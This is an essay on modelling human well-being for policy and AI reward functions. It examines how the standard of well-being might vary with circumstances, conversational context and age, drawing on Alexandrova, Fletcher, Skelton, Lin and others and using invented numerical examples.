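# Modelling Human Values When Well-Being Varies with Circumstances and Age

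## What a model of human values is, and three ways well-being can vary

A model of human values is a formal rule that uses facts about people to score or rank the things that could happen to them. Economists build such rules to compare public policies. AI researchers build them because many AI systems learn by trial and error from a reward function, which scores each outcome. Training strengthens whatever behaviour brings higher scores, and anything the function omits does not affect the score.

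It is hard to say what the rule should contain, because what is good for a person seems to depend on their age, their situation, what they know and what they care about at the time. A builder can handle some of this dependence easily, but some of it may make the project impossible.

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good for a person in itself, rather than what is useful to them or good for others. Money is useful for what it ultimately brings, perhaps comfort or time with friends, and those things may be part of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* emphasizes the words "good for". The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. Giving to charity may be morally good, but whether it is also good for the giver is an open question.

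### Pleasure, satisfied desire and objective goods

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. One is hedonism, the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classical utilitarian, measured an experience by how long it lasts and how intense it is, which resembles a formula. Hedonism is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. But adding up pleasure this way implies that a long enough life as an oyster, with only faint pleasures, is better than eighty good years as a human being, and many people would refuse that trade at any length. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give its users any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that the experiences weren't real. He thought plugging in would be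 a big mistake, which suggests that people want more than the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not treat this objection as decisive, because a hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure when they believe other things matter, and so would recoil from the machine even if hedonism were true.

Desire theorists hold that a person does well to the extent that they get what they want. The view rose with welfare economics, because economists can observe people's choices but not their pleasures. Its defenders have revised it in response to a series of counterexamples. A boy whose mother forbids him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger, so well-being cannot consist only in satisfying present desires. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life also has a problem. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates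 a strong craving for it every morning, and taking it would increase the total. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole avoids that result, but it still implies that a monk who has lived in seclusion since childhood does well by staying, even if he chooses to stay because he has no conception of anything else. Counting only what a fully informed person would want implies that John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass, does well by counting them. Some people accept that result, and others take it as a refutation of the theory.

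Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure or satisfied desire they bring. One difficulty is deciding what belongs on the list, and the proposals that Adler and Decancq (2021) collect in *Well-Being Measurement* differ. John Finnis includes play and religion, James Griffin includes neither, and George Sher lists having children and being a good parent. Critics also call such lists élitist, because they seem to credit people with benefits they neither enjoy nor want. A hybrid theory weakens this objection by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or desires it.

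### Well-being, preferences and values

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A value is a lasting concern that guides preferences across many choices. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly defines values as systematic preferences. For example, someone might prefer to take the train on Tuesday because they care about pollution, a value that might also guide many of their other choices.

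Both can differ from well-being. *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives several reasons for the difference. People want things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live. Finally, preferences adapt. Someone with few opportunities and little hope may come to want less, so satisfying their wants would still leave them badly off.

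Moral values also differ from well-being, because they concern how people should treat others. In Gabriel's example, stealing may be in a person's interest, but that does not entitle them to steal. Even a perfectly accurate model of one person's well-being would therefore cover only part of what that person values, and it would not determine what anyone should do when two people's interests conflict.

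Over time, it also matters whether people value something for its own sake or only as a means. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a single utility number hides this structure, because it records that a person values an outcome but not why. Suppose a woman gives up running after her doctor tells her it is ruining her knees. She still cares about her health as much as before and has only changed her belief about running, but a model that stores only "running: 8 out of 10" will record a change in her values.

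AI research has mostly failed to distinguish these notions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values and that 82% use preferences as a substitute for them. They also classed 53% as treating values as static, but pairs of readers agreed on that item only 51% of the time, so it deserves little weight. The sample covers only papers from 2016 to 2024. The failure to distinguish these notions also affects how models are trained. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human ratings, raters considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the developers then combined the answers into one reward signal. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that such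 a signal treats a deep moral commitment and a surface preference alike.

### The model as a function

Adler and Decancq write well-being in a general form, w(a, R), where a is a bundle of attributes, such as income, health and leisure, and R is the person's preference ranking over such bundles. Theories of well-being differ in how they use a and R. A desire theorist requires w to be higher for whichever bundle the person prefers. Under a simple list theory, w doesn't depend on R, so two people with the same attributes get the same score whatever they want. A hedonist can include just one attribute in a, the pleasantness of the person's experience.

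This form has no place for a date. Adler and Decancq assume that a person's preferences stay the same over their lifetime, and they concede that the assumption is a real restriction when a model covers several periods of life. To drop it, a builder can write the model as a function of a person p, their circumstances c and a date t. In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum:

W(p, c, t) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

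Each a measures how well one part of life is going, and its weight w is how much a change in that part affects the overall score. Both may depend on p, c and t. For some purposes, it is enough to rank the options without measuring how far apart they are.

Small models of this kind already work. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a traveller who chooses between two roads and cares about efficiency and sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts double, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so the highway wins although it is worse on the value the traveller cares about most. If the weight on efficiency rises from 2 to 3, the totals become −7.4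 and −7.5, and the city route wins. The weights also have no meaning apart from the units, so counting efficiency double can give a different answer if fuel is measured on a different scale.

A *comprehensive* model must do much more than this, because it scores or ranks all the options a person may face, in every part of life. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that someone has already named the relevant values for one domain, and they tested their method only in simulations. Economists also simplify. Work on optimal taxation often describes a person by consumption and leisure alone, and Adler and Decancq know of no rigorous account of how to balance accuracy against a manageable list of attributes. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) reasonably asks whether a system needs to model every value, and many uses surely don't require it.

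A *current* model gives verdicts that match the person or population as they are now. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that if preferences change, a system that follows a snapshot of them may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. Whether a model is current is independent of how much of life it covers. A model could cover every part of life as it stood ten years ago, or be up to date only about road journeys.

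### Three kinds of variation

Marta is an invented person, and the numbers below for her at ages 8, 35 and 80 are also made up. Each part of her life gets a score from 0 to 10, with its weight at that age in brackets. At age 8, "work" means school.

| | Age 8 | Age 35 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 9 (0.2) | 8 (0.2) | 4 (0.3) |
| Family | 8 (0.3) | 5 (0.3) | 9 (0.5) |
| Work | 2 (0.1) | 8 (0.4) | 1 (0.0) |
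| Play | 9 (0.4) | 3 (0.1) | 6 (0.2) |
| **Total, only the facts change (every weight 0.25)** | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| **Total, the weights change too** | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| **Total, the standard changes** | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In the first row of totals, the rule stays fixed and only the facts of Marta's life change. Her score falls steadily as she loses her health and gains time with her family.

In the next row the facts are the same, but the weights change with her age. At 80 she no longer minds having no work, and family makes up half of the total weight. Her old age now scores higher than her middle years. The weights affect the advice as well as the score. An option that adds a point of work and removes a point of play makes no difference to her score under equal weights. Under the changing weights, it raises her score by 0.3 at 35 and lowers it by 0.3 at 8.

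The last row changes the standard of well-being, the rule for what counts as doing well and how much each thing counts. Suppose pleasure is the right standard for a child, satisfied desire for an adult and an objective list for the old. At 8 Marta enjoys nearly every hour, so she scores 9.0. At 35 she has an excellent job but mostly wants to be at home with her children, so she scores 4.0. At 80 the equal-weight list gives 5.0, as before. Nobody could calculate the 9.0 or the 4.0 from the four scores above them, because those scores measure the wrong things. It is also doubtful that the three totals belong on one scale, since 9.0 is an amount of pleasure and 5.0 is a sum of goods.

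Philosophers dispute whether standards change in this way. Most are invariabilists, who think one theory of well-being is true of every subject. Variabilists deny this, and contextualists think the meaning of "well-being" depends on the setting in which someone judges it.

A model can account for changes in a person's circumstances. If what is good for Marta depends on whether she has arthritis, or on how near her grandchildren live, the modeller can include arthritis and distance as variables, and the rule stays fixed when they change. Weights that vary with age can likewise be written as a function of age. Even a change of standard can be written as a single rule, such as one that uses pleasure below a certain age and something else above it. Variation alone therefore never shows that a formal model is impossible. The important question is whether anyone could specify the function.

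### Four possible obstacles

A builder might fail to complete the model because no one can list the relevant variables, estimate the weights, or foresee the change, or because no fact settles which standard applies. These are the four problems to check for at each step in building and updating a model. Any other difficulty requires only more data or more variables.

There are reasons to think the list of variables is endless. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, most human values are implicit, and the number of relevant ones multiplies without limit once a person starts thinking about them. Values are also hard to write as rules. "Doctors must not share a patient's records without consent" expresses the value of privacy, but values depend on context, and *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* notes that a builder who embeds them as rules has to specify an exhaustive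 set of conditions. Even obvious variables can explain surprisingly little. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) report fundamental concerns about modelling well-being comprehensively, and cite a study of people towards the end of life in which illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported well-being. Still, a list can be long without being endless, and a missing variable does harm only if including it would reverse a ranking.

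Weights are hard to infer from choices. If the traveller takes the highway, an observer learns only that efficiency has less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability, and any weight from zero up to that figure explains the choice equally well. Further choices narrow the range. But researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour have long known that many different functions fit the same behaviour, and more observations of the same kind cannot distinguish functions that agree on all of them. Other kinds of evidence might, such as asking people to compare options they would never choose. The problem is harder for list theorists because they cannot rely on the person's own preferences, and Adler and Decancq know of no ready theory that would determine the function's shape instead. Applied work often simply uses a weighted average.

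Foresight matters because people make decisions at 35 that bind them at 80. If weights shifted with age in a regular way, a builder could learn the pattern from older people and include it in the model. A change that follows a bereavement or a conversion is much harder to anticipate. The model itself may also cause some of the change, since Gabriel and colleagues warn that AI assistants could influence their users' later preferences. Frequent remeasurement would keep a model current, but it would not help with a choice that Marta cannot reverse.

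If no fact settles which standard of well-being is right, that would be a different sort of failure, because no measurement could help. Gabriel argues that nobody can work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or believe, since people could be mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every theory of well-being, including hedonism, ultimately rests on reflective judgement. There could still be a fact to find, since argument can improve judgements and intuitions can be wrong. The practical damage may also be limited, because Gabriel thinks disagreement about well-being is relatively narrow, with most people accepting certain core elements, and a builder need not choose between standards when the same option is best by all of them. But Marta at 35 scores 6.0 by a list of goods and 4.0 by her own desires, and someone who knew everything about her life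 could still not tell, from those facts alone, which figure to use.

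## Choosing one standard or several for different circumstances

A doctor, a development economist and a close friend can all ask how the same woman is doing and look for different things. The doctor checks her health, the economist asks whether she has a minimum of income and services, and the friend wants to know whether her life is turning out as she hoped. They also set different thresholds for saying she is doing well. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, argues from cases like this that the standard of well-being itself depends on the setting, the purpose of the judgement and the people she is being compared with. If Alexandrova is right, someone building a model of human values won't find one correct standard to use in it.

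### Masha's three conversations

In Alexandrova's main example, a pregnant woman called Masha slips on an icy pavement and hurts her knee, and a stranger asks how she is doing. She needs help to reach a bench, but she is in no great pain and can get home, so the stranger judges that she is all right. Over dinner with a close friend, Masha admits that her partner's job is insecure, that she is unhappy about leaving her PhD and that she worries about becoming a stay-at-home mother. The friend concludes that she is not doing well. Then a social worker asks about money and support. Masha has savings, her partner's salary and relatives who would help, so the social worker concludes that she is doing well.

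Masha's life stays the same across these conversations, but Alexandrova identifies two things that change, in a passage from her 2017 book quoted in Fletcher's *Against contextualism about prudential discourse* (2019). *Threshold dependence* means that the amount of a good Masha needs in order to count as doing well varies with the setting. This is easy to model, because a builder can calculate one score and compare it with different cut-offs, just as the same height is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. *Constitutive dependence*, which is the real threat to a single standard, means that the goods themselves vary, from physical comfort to hopes to money.

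Alexandrova considers three explanations. *Circumscription* is the view that only the most general judgement, the friend's, is about well-being, and that the other speakers use the word carelessly to mean something else. *Differential realisation* is the view that "well-being" has one meaning but that different things satisfy it in different circumstances. A stable mood might satisfy it for a person with depression, and basic medicine and schooling for a person in deep poverty. *Contextualism* is the view that the meaning itself shifts with the setting, so the friend and the social worker attribute different properties to Masha. On this view, the philosopher's all-things-considered judgement applies in only one of many settings.

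She prefers contextualism because she thinks it explains the variety best. Circumscription implies that much everyday and scientific usage is mistaken, although the social worker doesn't seem confused. Differential realisation fits the cases of the depressed patient and the poor villager, whose circumstances differ. It fits Masha's case less well, because her circumstances stay the same and only the questioner changes.

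### Theories for particular people and purposes

Alexandrova also has a practical argument. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a questionnaire for diabetes patients really measures their well-being. Hedonism, desire theory and list theory, which she calls high theories, are about human beings in general, and she thinks nobody could deduce from any of them that the questionnaire succeeds. She recommends *mid-level theories* made for a particular kind of person and a particular purpose. Besser's *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, a review of the book of that name, says that such a theory has to specify the kind of person it covers, which may be as specific as adopted toddlers with Down's syndrome or people caring for an ill spouse. The inquirer's relationship to that person also matters, since an old friend will have a more demanding notion of well-being in mind than a passer-by.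 Finally, an inquirer with the resources to change someone's life substantially should take that into account when setting the threshold. Alexandrova's own worked example is a theory of child well-being.

This is a good argument for writing mid-level theories, but a weak one for having several standards. An engineer cannot derive a bridge inspection form from the laws of mechanics alone, but that does not show that different bridges obey different laws. Besser has a related worry that if high theories inspire mid-level theories without justifying them, it is unclear what high theories are for. Miller (2022) argues in *Well-being Monism Defended* that a single theory can accommodate all the variety that pluralists describe. Her candidate is Michael Bishop's network theory, on which a person does well by having feelings, attitudes and successes that sustain one another. Alexandrova herself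 allows that all talk of well-being may have some common core. So the case for contextualism rests mainly on examples like Masha.

### Fletcher's objection

Guy Fletcher agrees that the threshold for doing well varies with circumstances. A visitor can truthfully tell a patient a few days after a bad accident that she is doing really well, meaning well for someone in her condition. But Fletcher thinks the goods that make up well-being stay the same. On his view, which he calls *aspectualism*, people attend to different aspects of well-being and speak loosely when they describe one aspect as if it were the whole. The stranger is asking mainly about pain, and the social worker about resources that usually lead to well-being. If pressed on whether money and relatives are all there is to a good life, the social worker would presumably say that the rest is outside her job. Similarly, an electrician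 who has checked only the wiring may say that a flat is safe for a child.

Fletcher's main test is to imagine that the stranger and the friend meet. The stranger says that Masha is doing OK. If the two meant different things by "doing OK", the friend could answer, "Yes, and she is not doing OK." That sounds wrong, and the friend would more naturally say, "No, she isn't." The stranger would then explain that he meant she is doing OK physically.

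Fletcher needs to show that the standard is fixed, and the oddness of the friend's answer cannot show this because moving thresholds produce it too. In another of his examples, Jules is better off than most people alive but worse off than any of his friends. "Yes, and Jules is not doing well" would sound just as strange, although on Fletcher's own account Jules is doing well by one threshold and badly by the other. The stranger's retreat to "physically" is better evidence, because it suggests that he took his judgement to be partial all along. The social worker would retreat in the same way and the friend would not, as one would expect if the friend were judging the whole and the others were judging parts of it. However, this evidence comes from imagined conversations in which Fletcher supplies the replies himself.

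In *Diversity of Meaning and the Value of a Concept*, Hawkins (2019) doubts that the stranger is discussing well-being. Words such as "okay" have many uses, and strangers owe each other only limited help, chiefly to prevent serious harm. When Masha says she is okay, she releases the stranger from that obligation. This seems right, which leaves the social worker as the harder case.

Hawkins's more important point about the social worker is that money and support are useful measures only as long as they go along with well-being in the wider sense. She supposes they became the test because research had linked their absence to bad outcomes for mothers and children. If a group of mothers had plenty of both but were severely depressed, they would all pass the checklist, and nobody could call that a mistake without a wider notion of well-being. Anyone who builds a model of human values around a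 narrow score has the same problem.

### A shared subject without a shared standard

Fletcher argues that if contextualism is true, people who study well-being in different settings systematically talk past each other. Östlund (2024), in *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities*, tries to answer him without giving up contextualism. Hedonists and desire theorists disagree about what makes something good for a person, but their dispute is genuine because both aim to describe this correctly. Contextualists can share a similar aim, to work out which standard suits which setting, so they can have a common subject without sharing one concept or one standard.

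Östlund also contrasts contextualism with Fletcher's view, on which there is a complete list of goods and part of it applies in each setting. A contextualist can hold that goods A and B count in one setting and B and C in another, and that there is no setting in which A, B and C together are the standard. Two settings may even have no goods in common.

Östlund's reply works for theorists, who are trying to match standards to settings. It is less convincing for the stranger and the friend, who are only talking about Masha. It also doesn't help anyone decide between options, since he accepts that people need a shared standard to compare two arrangements as better or worse. In his example, one adviser wants to promote pleasant addictive substances because of how they feel, and another wants to prohibit them for the sake of health. If contextualism is true, the two advisers do not contradict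 each other about what is good for people, but the government still can't both promote and prohibit the substances.

Östlund does limit what any local standard can count as good. He proposes *disqualification criteria* that rule out things such as torture, homelessness, domination and unending addiction, which are bad for people in every setting.

Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, thinks this limit undermines contextualism. She works within the capability approach, which assesses lives by what people are really able to do and be, such as eating enough or getting an education, whether or not they do so. Ingrid Robeyns, a leading defender of the approach, treats it as an open framework in which each community chooses its own list of capabilities through a democratic procedure. Gavran Miloš objects that a list based on local wants would inherit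 the problem of adapted preferences. Women whose families expect them to eat last and stay out of school may come to want neither food nor schooling, and the list could then omit both. Calling those wants distorted requires a standard from outside the local procedure. She adds that universal harms point to universal goods. If isolation is bad for everyone, then being able to form ties with others is good for everyone, and enough such examples would give a single concept of well-being.

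Gavran Miloš's objection to purely procedural lists is strong. A builder who surveyed those women and fitted a model to their answers would reproduce the injustice, however large the survey. The argument is weaker against Östlund. If isolation is a universal harm, a life with it is worse than an otherwise identical life without it, but this does not settle whether a life full of friendship is better than one full of absorbing work. Östlund can also accept some universal goods and still hold that others vary. Gavran Miloš concedes that universal harms do not yield a fully specified list. Both could therefore write the same minimum into every model and disagree only about whether a single standard applies above it.

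Gavran Miloš's objection to Alexandrova's comparison between well-being and knowledge is more successful. Epistemic contextualists hold that the standard for "knowing" something shifts with the conversation, and Alexandrova says that talk of well-being works the same way. In everyday life a person knows that she has hands, but in an argument with a sceptic she may not count as knowing it. Gavran Miloš replies that for contextualists only the required certainty changes, and knowledge remains the same thing. The comparison therefore supports the view that thresholds shift, which Fletcher accepts anyway, but not the view that the list of goods changes.

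Another reason Robeyns avoids a fixed list is that care work can be good for a person in moderation and bad when it takes up many hours. But the number of hours is one more circumstance, like Marta's arthritis, that a builder can include as a variable.

### From the three readings to three designs

Circumscription suggests one narrow model that scores only overall well-being. Physical safety and financial security get separate measures under their own names, so nobody can mistake them for overall well-being. But overall well-being is the hardest of these to measure, and researchers tend to substitute something easier. Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020), in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, describe how happiness economists have come to rely on a single question about life satisfaction, although the answers do not track people's emotional state. Health researchers favour EQ-5D, a short questionnaire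 that turns a state of health into one number and performs worse for mental disorders than for physical ones. A builder who adopted either as the measure of well-being would apply one field's convenient instrument to every part of life.

Differential realisation suggests *one function with circumstances as variables*. Happiness economists already estimate roughly this kind of equation, relating reported well-being to facts such as income and employment. Mitchell and Alexandrova note that the coefficients might be adjusted to different conditions while the form of the equation stays the same. They also note that economists have used the framework to weigh the costs and benefits of ending the UK's Covid-19 lockdown. Its great advantage is that it scores every option on one scale. Mitchell and Alexandrova object that the variables are whatever official statistics happen to contain, and that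 we cannot learn from the coefficients why anything makes people better off. These faults are serious, but interviews, fieldwork and better variables could reduce them.

Adding more variables would not help with Masha. Her circumstances are the same in all three conversations, so a function of her circumstances gives the same answer each time. To get three answers, the builder would have to include the questioner as a variable. Her well-being score would then rise when her friend left and the social worker arrived, which is absurd if the score is meant to measure what is good for her.

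Fletcher's view avoids this. The builder keeps one list of goods and one overall score, and reports whichever part of the score the questioner needs, with a suitable threshold. But the thresholds need to be chosen carefully. Fletcher observes that people might say Jules is doing well "for an older man" because they expect older men to do badly. A service that helped only people below such a threshold would ignore older men who were doing badly but no worse than expected.

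Contextualism suggests building several models, with a rule for choosing among them. Östlund imagines one list of capabilities for services that help homeless people and a partly different list for services that help people with addictions, with no master list underlying both. Each model can be short, and a builder can test it on the people it is for. The difficulty is that two models may apply to the same decision, as they would for a homeless person with an addiction.

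Suppose Masha can either take a salaried office job or go back to her PhD. The scores below are invented, and each model takes a simple average of the goods it counts.

| | Office job | PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 8 | 4 |
| Support from others | 6 | 6 |
| Hopes | 3 | 8 |
| Mood | 4 | 7 |
| **Social worker's model (money, support)** | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| **Friend's model (hopes, mood)** | 3.5 | 7.5 |

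The social worker's model favours the job and the friend's model favours the PhD. Choosing the model by who is asking would always give an answer, but what Masha should do would then depend on the questioner's occupation. Anyone who could choose the setting could also get the result they wanted. If Masha asked for herself, she would have no reason to leave out either pair of goods.

One commenter on Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, a post on a news site for philosophers, asked what to do when promoting well-being as development economists define it conflicts with promoting it as developmental psychologists define it. The reply was that the conflict creates a new setting, which needs its own, more general concept of well-being, and that the justification for any such concept would have to be political and pragmatic.

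That is sensible, but the more general model has to weigh money against hopes, which neither of the narrower ones does. If support, hopes and mood share the remaining weight equally, the office job comes out ahead only when money has more than 0.4 of the total. Further conflicts would require further general models, and a family of ten models has 45 pairs that might conflict. A builder who kept merging them would end up with the all-things-considered judgement that Hawkins wants to keep. Fletcher would expect there to be a correct weight for money, even if it is hard to find. On the contextualist reply, choosing the weight is partly a political decision that data about Masha can't settle.

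Thresholds can prevent some of these conflicts. A social worker's task is to find mothers at risk, not to rank careers. If her model only checks that an option scores at least 4, the job and the PhD both pass. The friend's model, with the same threshold, rejects the job, so the family of models recommends the PhD. But if the social worker's threshold is 6, the PhD fails her check and the job still fails the friend's, so someone has to decide how much money matters to Masha compared with her hopes.

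## Choosing one standard or several for different ages and for a whole life

Variabilists, unlike contextualists, let the standard of well-being vary with the person whose life is being judged, and age is an obvious reason to do so. A three-year-old has no career or considered plans, so nearly every three-year-old would count as badly off under a standard that gives those things most of the weight. Aristotle came close to accepting this. He thought that well-being consists in activity that expresses moral and intellectual excellence, which children cannot yet manage, and that people who call a boy happy are only congratulating him on his prospects. Anthony Skelton (2018), in *Children and well-being*, replies that a sick child can be doing badly now even if she has every prospect of a good life once she recovers. Aristotle's conclusion also depends on assuming there is only one way to do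 well.

### What is good for young children

In an earlier paper, *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children* (2015), Skelton examined how well the main theories of well-being apply to toddlers. Desire theories do badly because a toddler's desires are too few to cover everything that matters to her. Many adults would refuse Nozick's experience machine because they want to live in the real world. A toddler may have no such desire, yet plugging her in still seems bad for her. Asking what she would want if she were fully informed doesn't help, because a toddler who understood all the relevant facts would no longer have a toddler's point of view, and might favour the adult she will become over the child she is now. Some objective lists have a similar fault. David Brink's list centres on reflective life plans and relationships of mutual respect, which are beyond a small child.

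Hedonism fits toddlers much better. Skelton objects to it by comparing two afternoons, one that a child spends playing with friends and one that she spends watching television. Both contain equal happiness, and neither is more likely to make her happier later. He thinks the first is still better for her, so he concludes that happiness isn't all that matters. But he thinks that no child does well without it. In another of his examples, a girl works hard to get into the top ice hockey team and enjoys the work, but feels nothing once she is playing in it. She has what she wanted, but it is hard to believe that she is now doing well.

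Skelton concludes that a young child does well when she is happy in things worthy of happiness, and he names intellectual activity, loving relationships and play. The relationships needn't be equal, since a child can depend on a grandparent who loves her. The play that matters most is spontaneous and has no purpose beyond itself. Happiness from other sources, such as a sweet drink, counts a little.

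A weighted sum cannot express this theory, because it would add points for play that a child hated. Multiplying happiness by worth comes closer. As an invented example, suppose happiness runs from 0 to 10 and each activity's worth from 0 to 1. An hour of play with happiness 8 and worth 1 scores 8. The same happiness from sweets, with worth 0.2, scores 1.6, and play that brings no happiness scores 0. Skelton admits that the last result is hard to accept. A stimulating relationship with a teacher seems to do a child some good even if she takes no happiness in it. By 2018 he allowed that an objective list might be the best theory for children after all.

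Much of this argument has little to do with age. The example of the two afternoons would be just as good an objection to hedonism about adults, and other utilitarians have defended the same kind of hybrid theory without applying it to children. Age does matter to the part about authority, because an adult's settled view of her own life has a presumption in its favour, while a toddler has no settled view to defer to.

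### The goods of childhood

Skelton compares longer lists that other philosophers have proposed. Samantha Brennan includes unstructured imaginative play, physical affection, time outdoors and chances to contribute to the household. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift include sexual innocence and being carefree as parts of an enjoyable childhood. David Wendler includes a child's own hopes and projects. These writers mostly want to show that some things are good in childhood regardless of what they contribute to adult life. Variabilism needs the stronger claim that some things are good for children but not for adults. Affection and time outdoors don't support that claim, since adults benefit from them too. Being carefree is the best candidate, because a carefree parent of three may well be neglecting a responsibility.

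Sarah Hannan doubts that being carefree is good even for children, who may not understand what they will lose by being carefree about school. She argues that childhood as a whole is bad for children. They are poor at figuring out how to get what they want, they have no stable set of values, other people control nearly everything they do, and they cannot meet their own basic needs. She thinks these evils outweigh whatever goods children have. Skelton asks her to consider a boy absorbed in a game he has invented with a friend, in the sun, with loving parents watching. The boy can't make his own lunch, but this doesn't seem to make his afternoon bad for him. Skelton also points out that Hannan gives no argument that the evils outweigh the goods. Her view is more plausible for infants, who have no values at all and cry often.

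Anca Gheaus describes the two views of childhood behind this dispute. In one, children are unfinished adults, and in the other they have privileged access to some sources of value. The choice between these views affects any comparison between ages. Tomlin, in *Saplings or Caterpillars*, argues that if one standard measures both children and adults, children are worse off. A model with two standards avoids that conclusion but may lose the common scale. Without that scale, it could rank a child's options and an adult's options separately, but could not determine whether a scarce medicine would do more good for the child or the adult.

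### Adolescents

Sam and Hilary are sixteen, need a blood transfusion to survive, and understand their situation. Sam accepts the transfusion and Hilary refuses. In *Treating Adolescents Differently*, Skelton, Black and Forsberg think that Sam's consent is enough but that a parent or a court may overrule Hilary's refusal. When a sixteen-year-old receives a marriage proposal, by contrast, they think her refusal is final but her acceptance needs someone else's approval. They explain both cases by *shielding*, the freedom to make choices with a safety net, which they think is good for adolescents in itself. They argue that neither vulnerability nor high stakes can explain the cases, because adults who are vulnerable or face high stakes keep the right to refuse treatment.

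The cases are persuasive about who should decide, but less so about what is good for Hilary. A court might overrule a boy of sixteen but respect the decision of a man of forty, even if the transfusion would be equally good for both, because the man has an authority over his own life that the boy has not yet acquired. Treating them differently therefore doesn't require a different standard of well-being for each.

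Their account of how the standard changes is more useful to a builder. They hold that well-being depends mainly on objective goods in early childhood and mainly on a person's own attitudes in adulthood, and that the change is gradual and uneven. A builder could write this as

W = (1 − m) × O + m × S

where O is the score on a list of goods, S is the score by the person's own attitudes, and m is maturity, which rises from 0 to 1. Suppose a teenager is thinking of leaving school to join a band. Staying has an O of 8 and an S of 3, and leaving has an O of 3 and an S of 7. If m is 0.3, staying wins by 6.5 to 4.2. If m is 0.8, leaving wins by 6.2 to 4.0. The verdict changes at about 0.56, and it is unclear what would count as measuring maturity that precisely. Skelton and colleagues accept that in borderline cases there may be no fact about whether someone has passed from one stage to the next.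 More data about the teenager would not help with those cases.

### Lin's newborn

Eden Lin defends invariabilism in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018). He accepts that variabilism seems natural because the beings whose lives can go well or badly differ so greatly, but argues that these differences do not support it. A baby cannot appreciate a painting, but it doesn't follow that appreciating one would not be good for him if he could. Skelton and colleagues reply that this saves invariabilism by making it irrelevant in practice, since people caring for a baby can ignore goods he cannot get, and the goods they pursue will still differ by age. This seems right for choosing among a baby's options. It does not settle comparisons between a baby and an adult, because modellers must decide whether the baby's lack of autonomy lowers his score or is left out of it.

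Lin's *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare* gives a stronger argument. Some theories hold that things are good for a person only if the person values them, which includes believing that they are good. No such theory can be true of newborns, who can do well without such beliefs. Defenders of these theories therefore say that they are true only of people who are capable of valuing things.

Lin then imagines a baby whose life is full of pleasure and almost free of pain. Suppose that hedonism is the right theory for him and that he scores 9. As he grows, his life stays just as pleasant. Then he becomes able to value things, but does not value anything yet. If the adult theory now applies, nothing is good for him any more, and his score falls from 9 to 0. Lin finds it incredible that merely gaining this capacity could ruin his life, and concludes that the adult theory isn't true of adults either.

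A gradual transition does not remove the problem. If pleasure replaces the list of goods in the formula above, the boy's score falls to 4.5 when m reaches 0.5 and to 0 when m reaches 1. His well-being now falls gradually, but still for no reason that anyone who loved him could identify. Skelton and colleagues suggest that a new capacity for rational reflection might explain why pleasure comes to matter differently, and perhaps even why someone's well-being would fall, which comes close to accepting the result that Lin considers unacceptable.

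Lin's argument does not affect a theory on which pleasure counts throughout life and valued things count in addition, because the baby keeps the score of 9 and can only add to it. But the argument is a problem for Skelton's suggestion that pleasure in play counts at first for infants, and that satisfaction, which involves some judgement, takes over once a child can judge. A child who could judge but had not yet begun to would lose most of her score, even though she kept the pleasure.

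In *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017), Lin recommends testing theories of well-being on newborns, even theories meant only for adults. A builder can adapt this to check any model that changes its rule with age, by increasing only a person's capacities, holding everything else in their life fixed, and seeing whether their well-being score drops.

### One explanation for several lists

Andrée-Anne Cormier and Mauro Rossi defend a single theory for children and adults. According to Skelton and colleagues, Cormier and Rossi ask why becoming an adult should change the value of something like pleasure, and they see no plausible tipping point at which it could. They also distinguish the question of which things are good for a person from the question of why those things are good. Lists of childhood goods answer only the first question, so the same explanation may apply to children and adults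 even if their lists differ.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that at age 8 Marta gets 6 units of enjoyment from an hour of make-believe and 1 from an hour at a concert, and that at 35 the figures are reversed. The single rule "add up the enjoyment" puts make-believe on the child's list of goods and concerts on the adult's. A model builder who only made lists might conclude that the standard of well-being had changed. Desire theory would also produce different lists from one standard if Marta wanted different things at the two ages. Carefreeness might also be good at every age when it is pleasant and harms nobody, and adults might just have fewer occasions for it.

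This rule lets the modeller score different ages on one scale, without choosing a birthday on which one list replaces another. It also covers exceptions. If Marta has a daughter and finds at 35 that she loves make-believe again, the rule counts it, while a fixed list for adults would leave it out. If nobody has drawn up a list for a particular age, the modeller can find out what people of that age enjoy.

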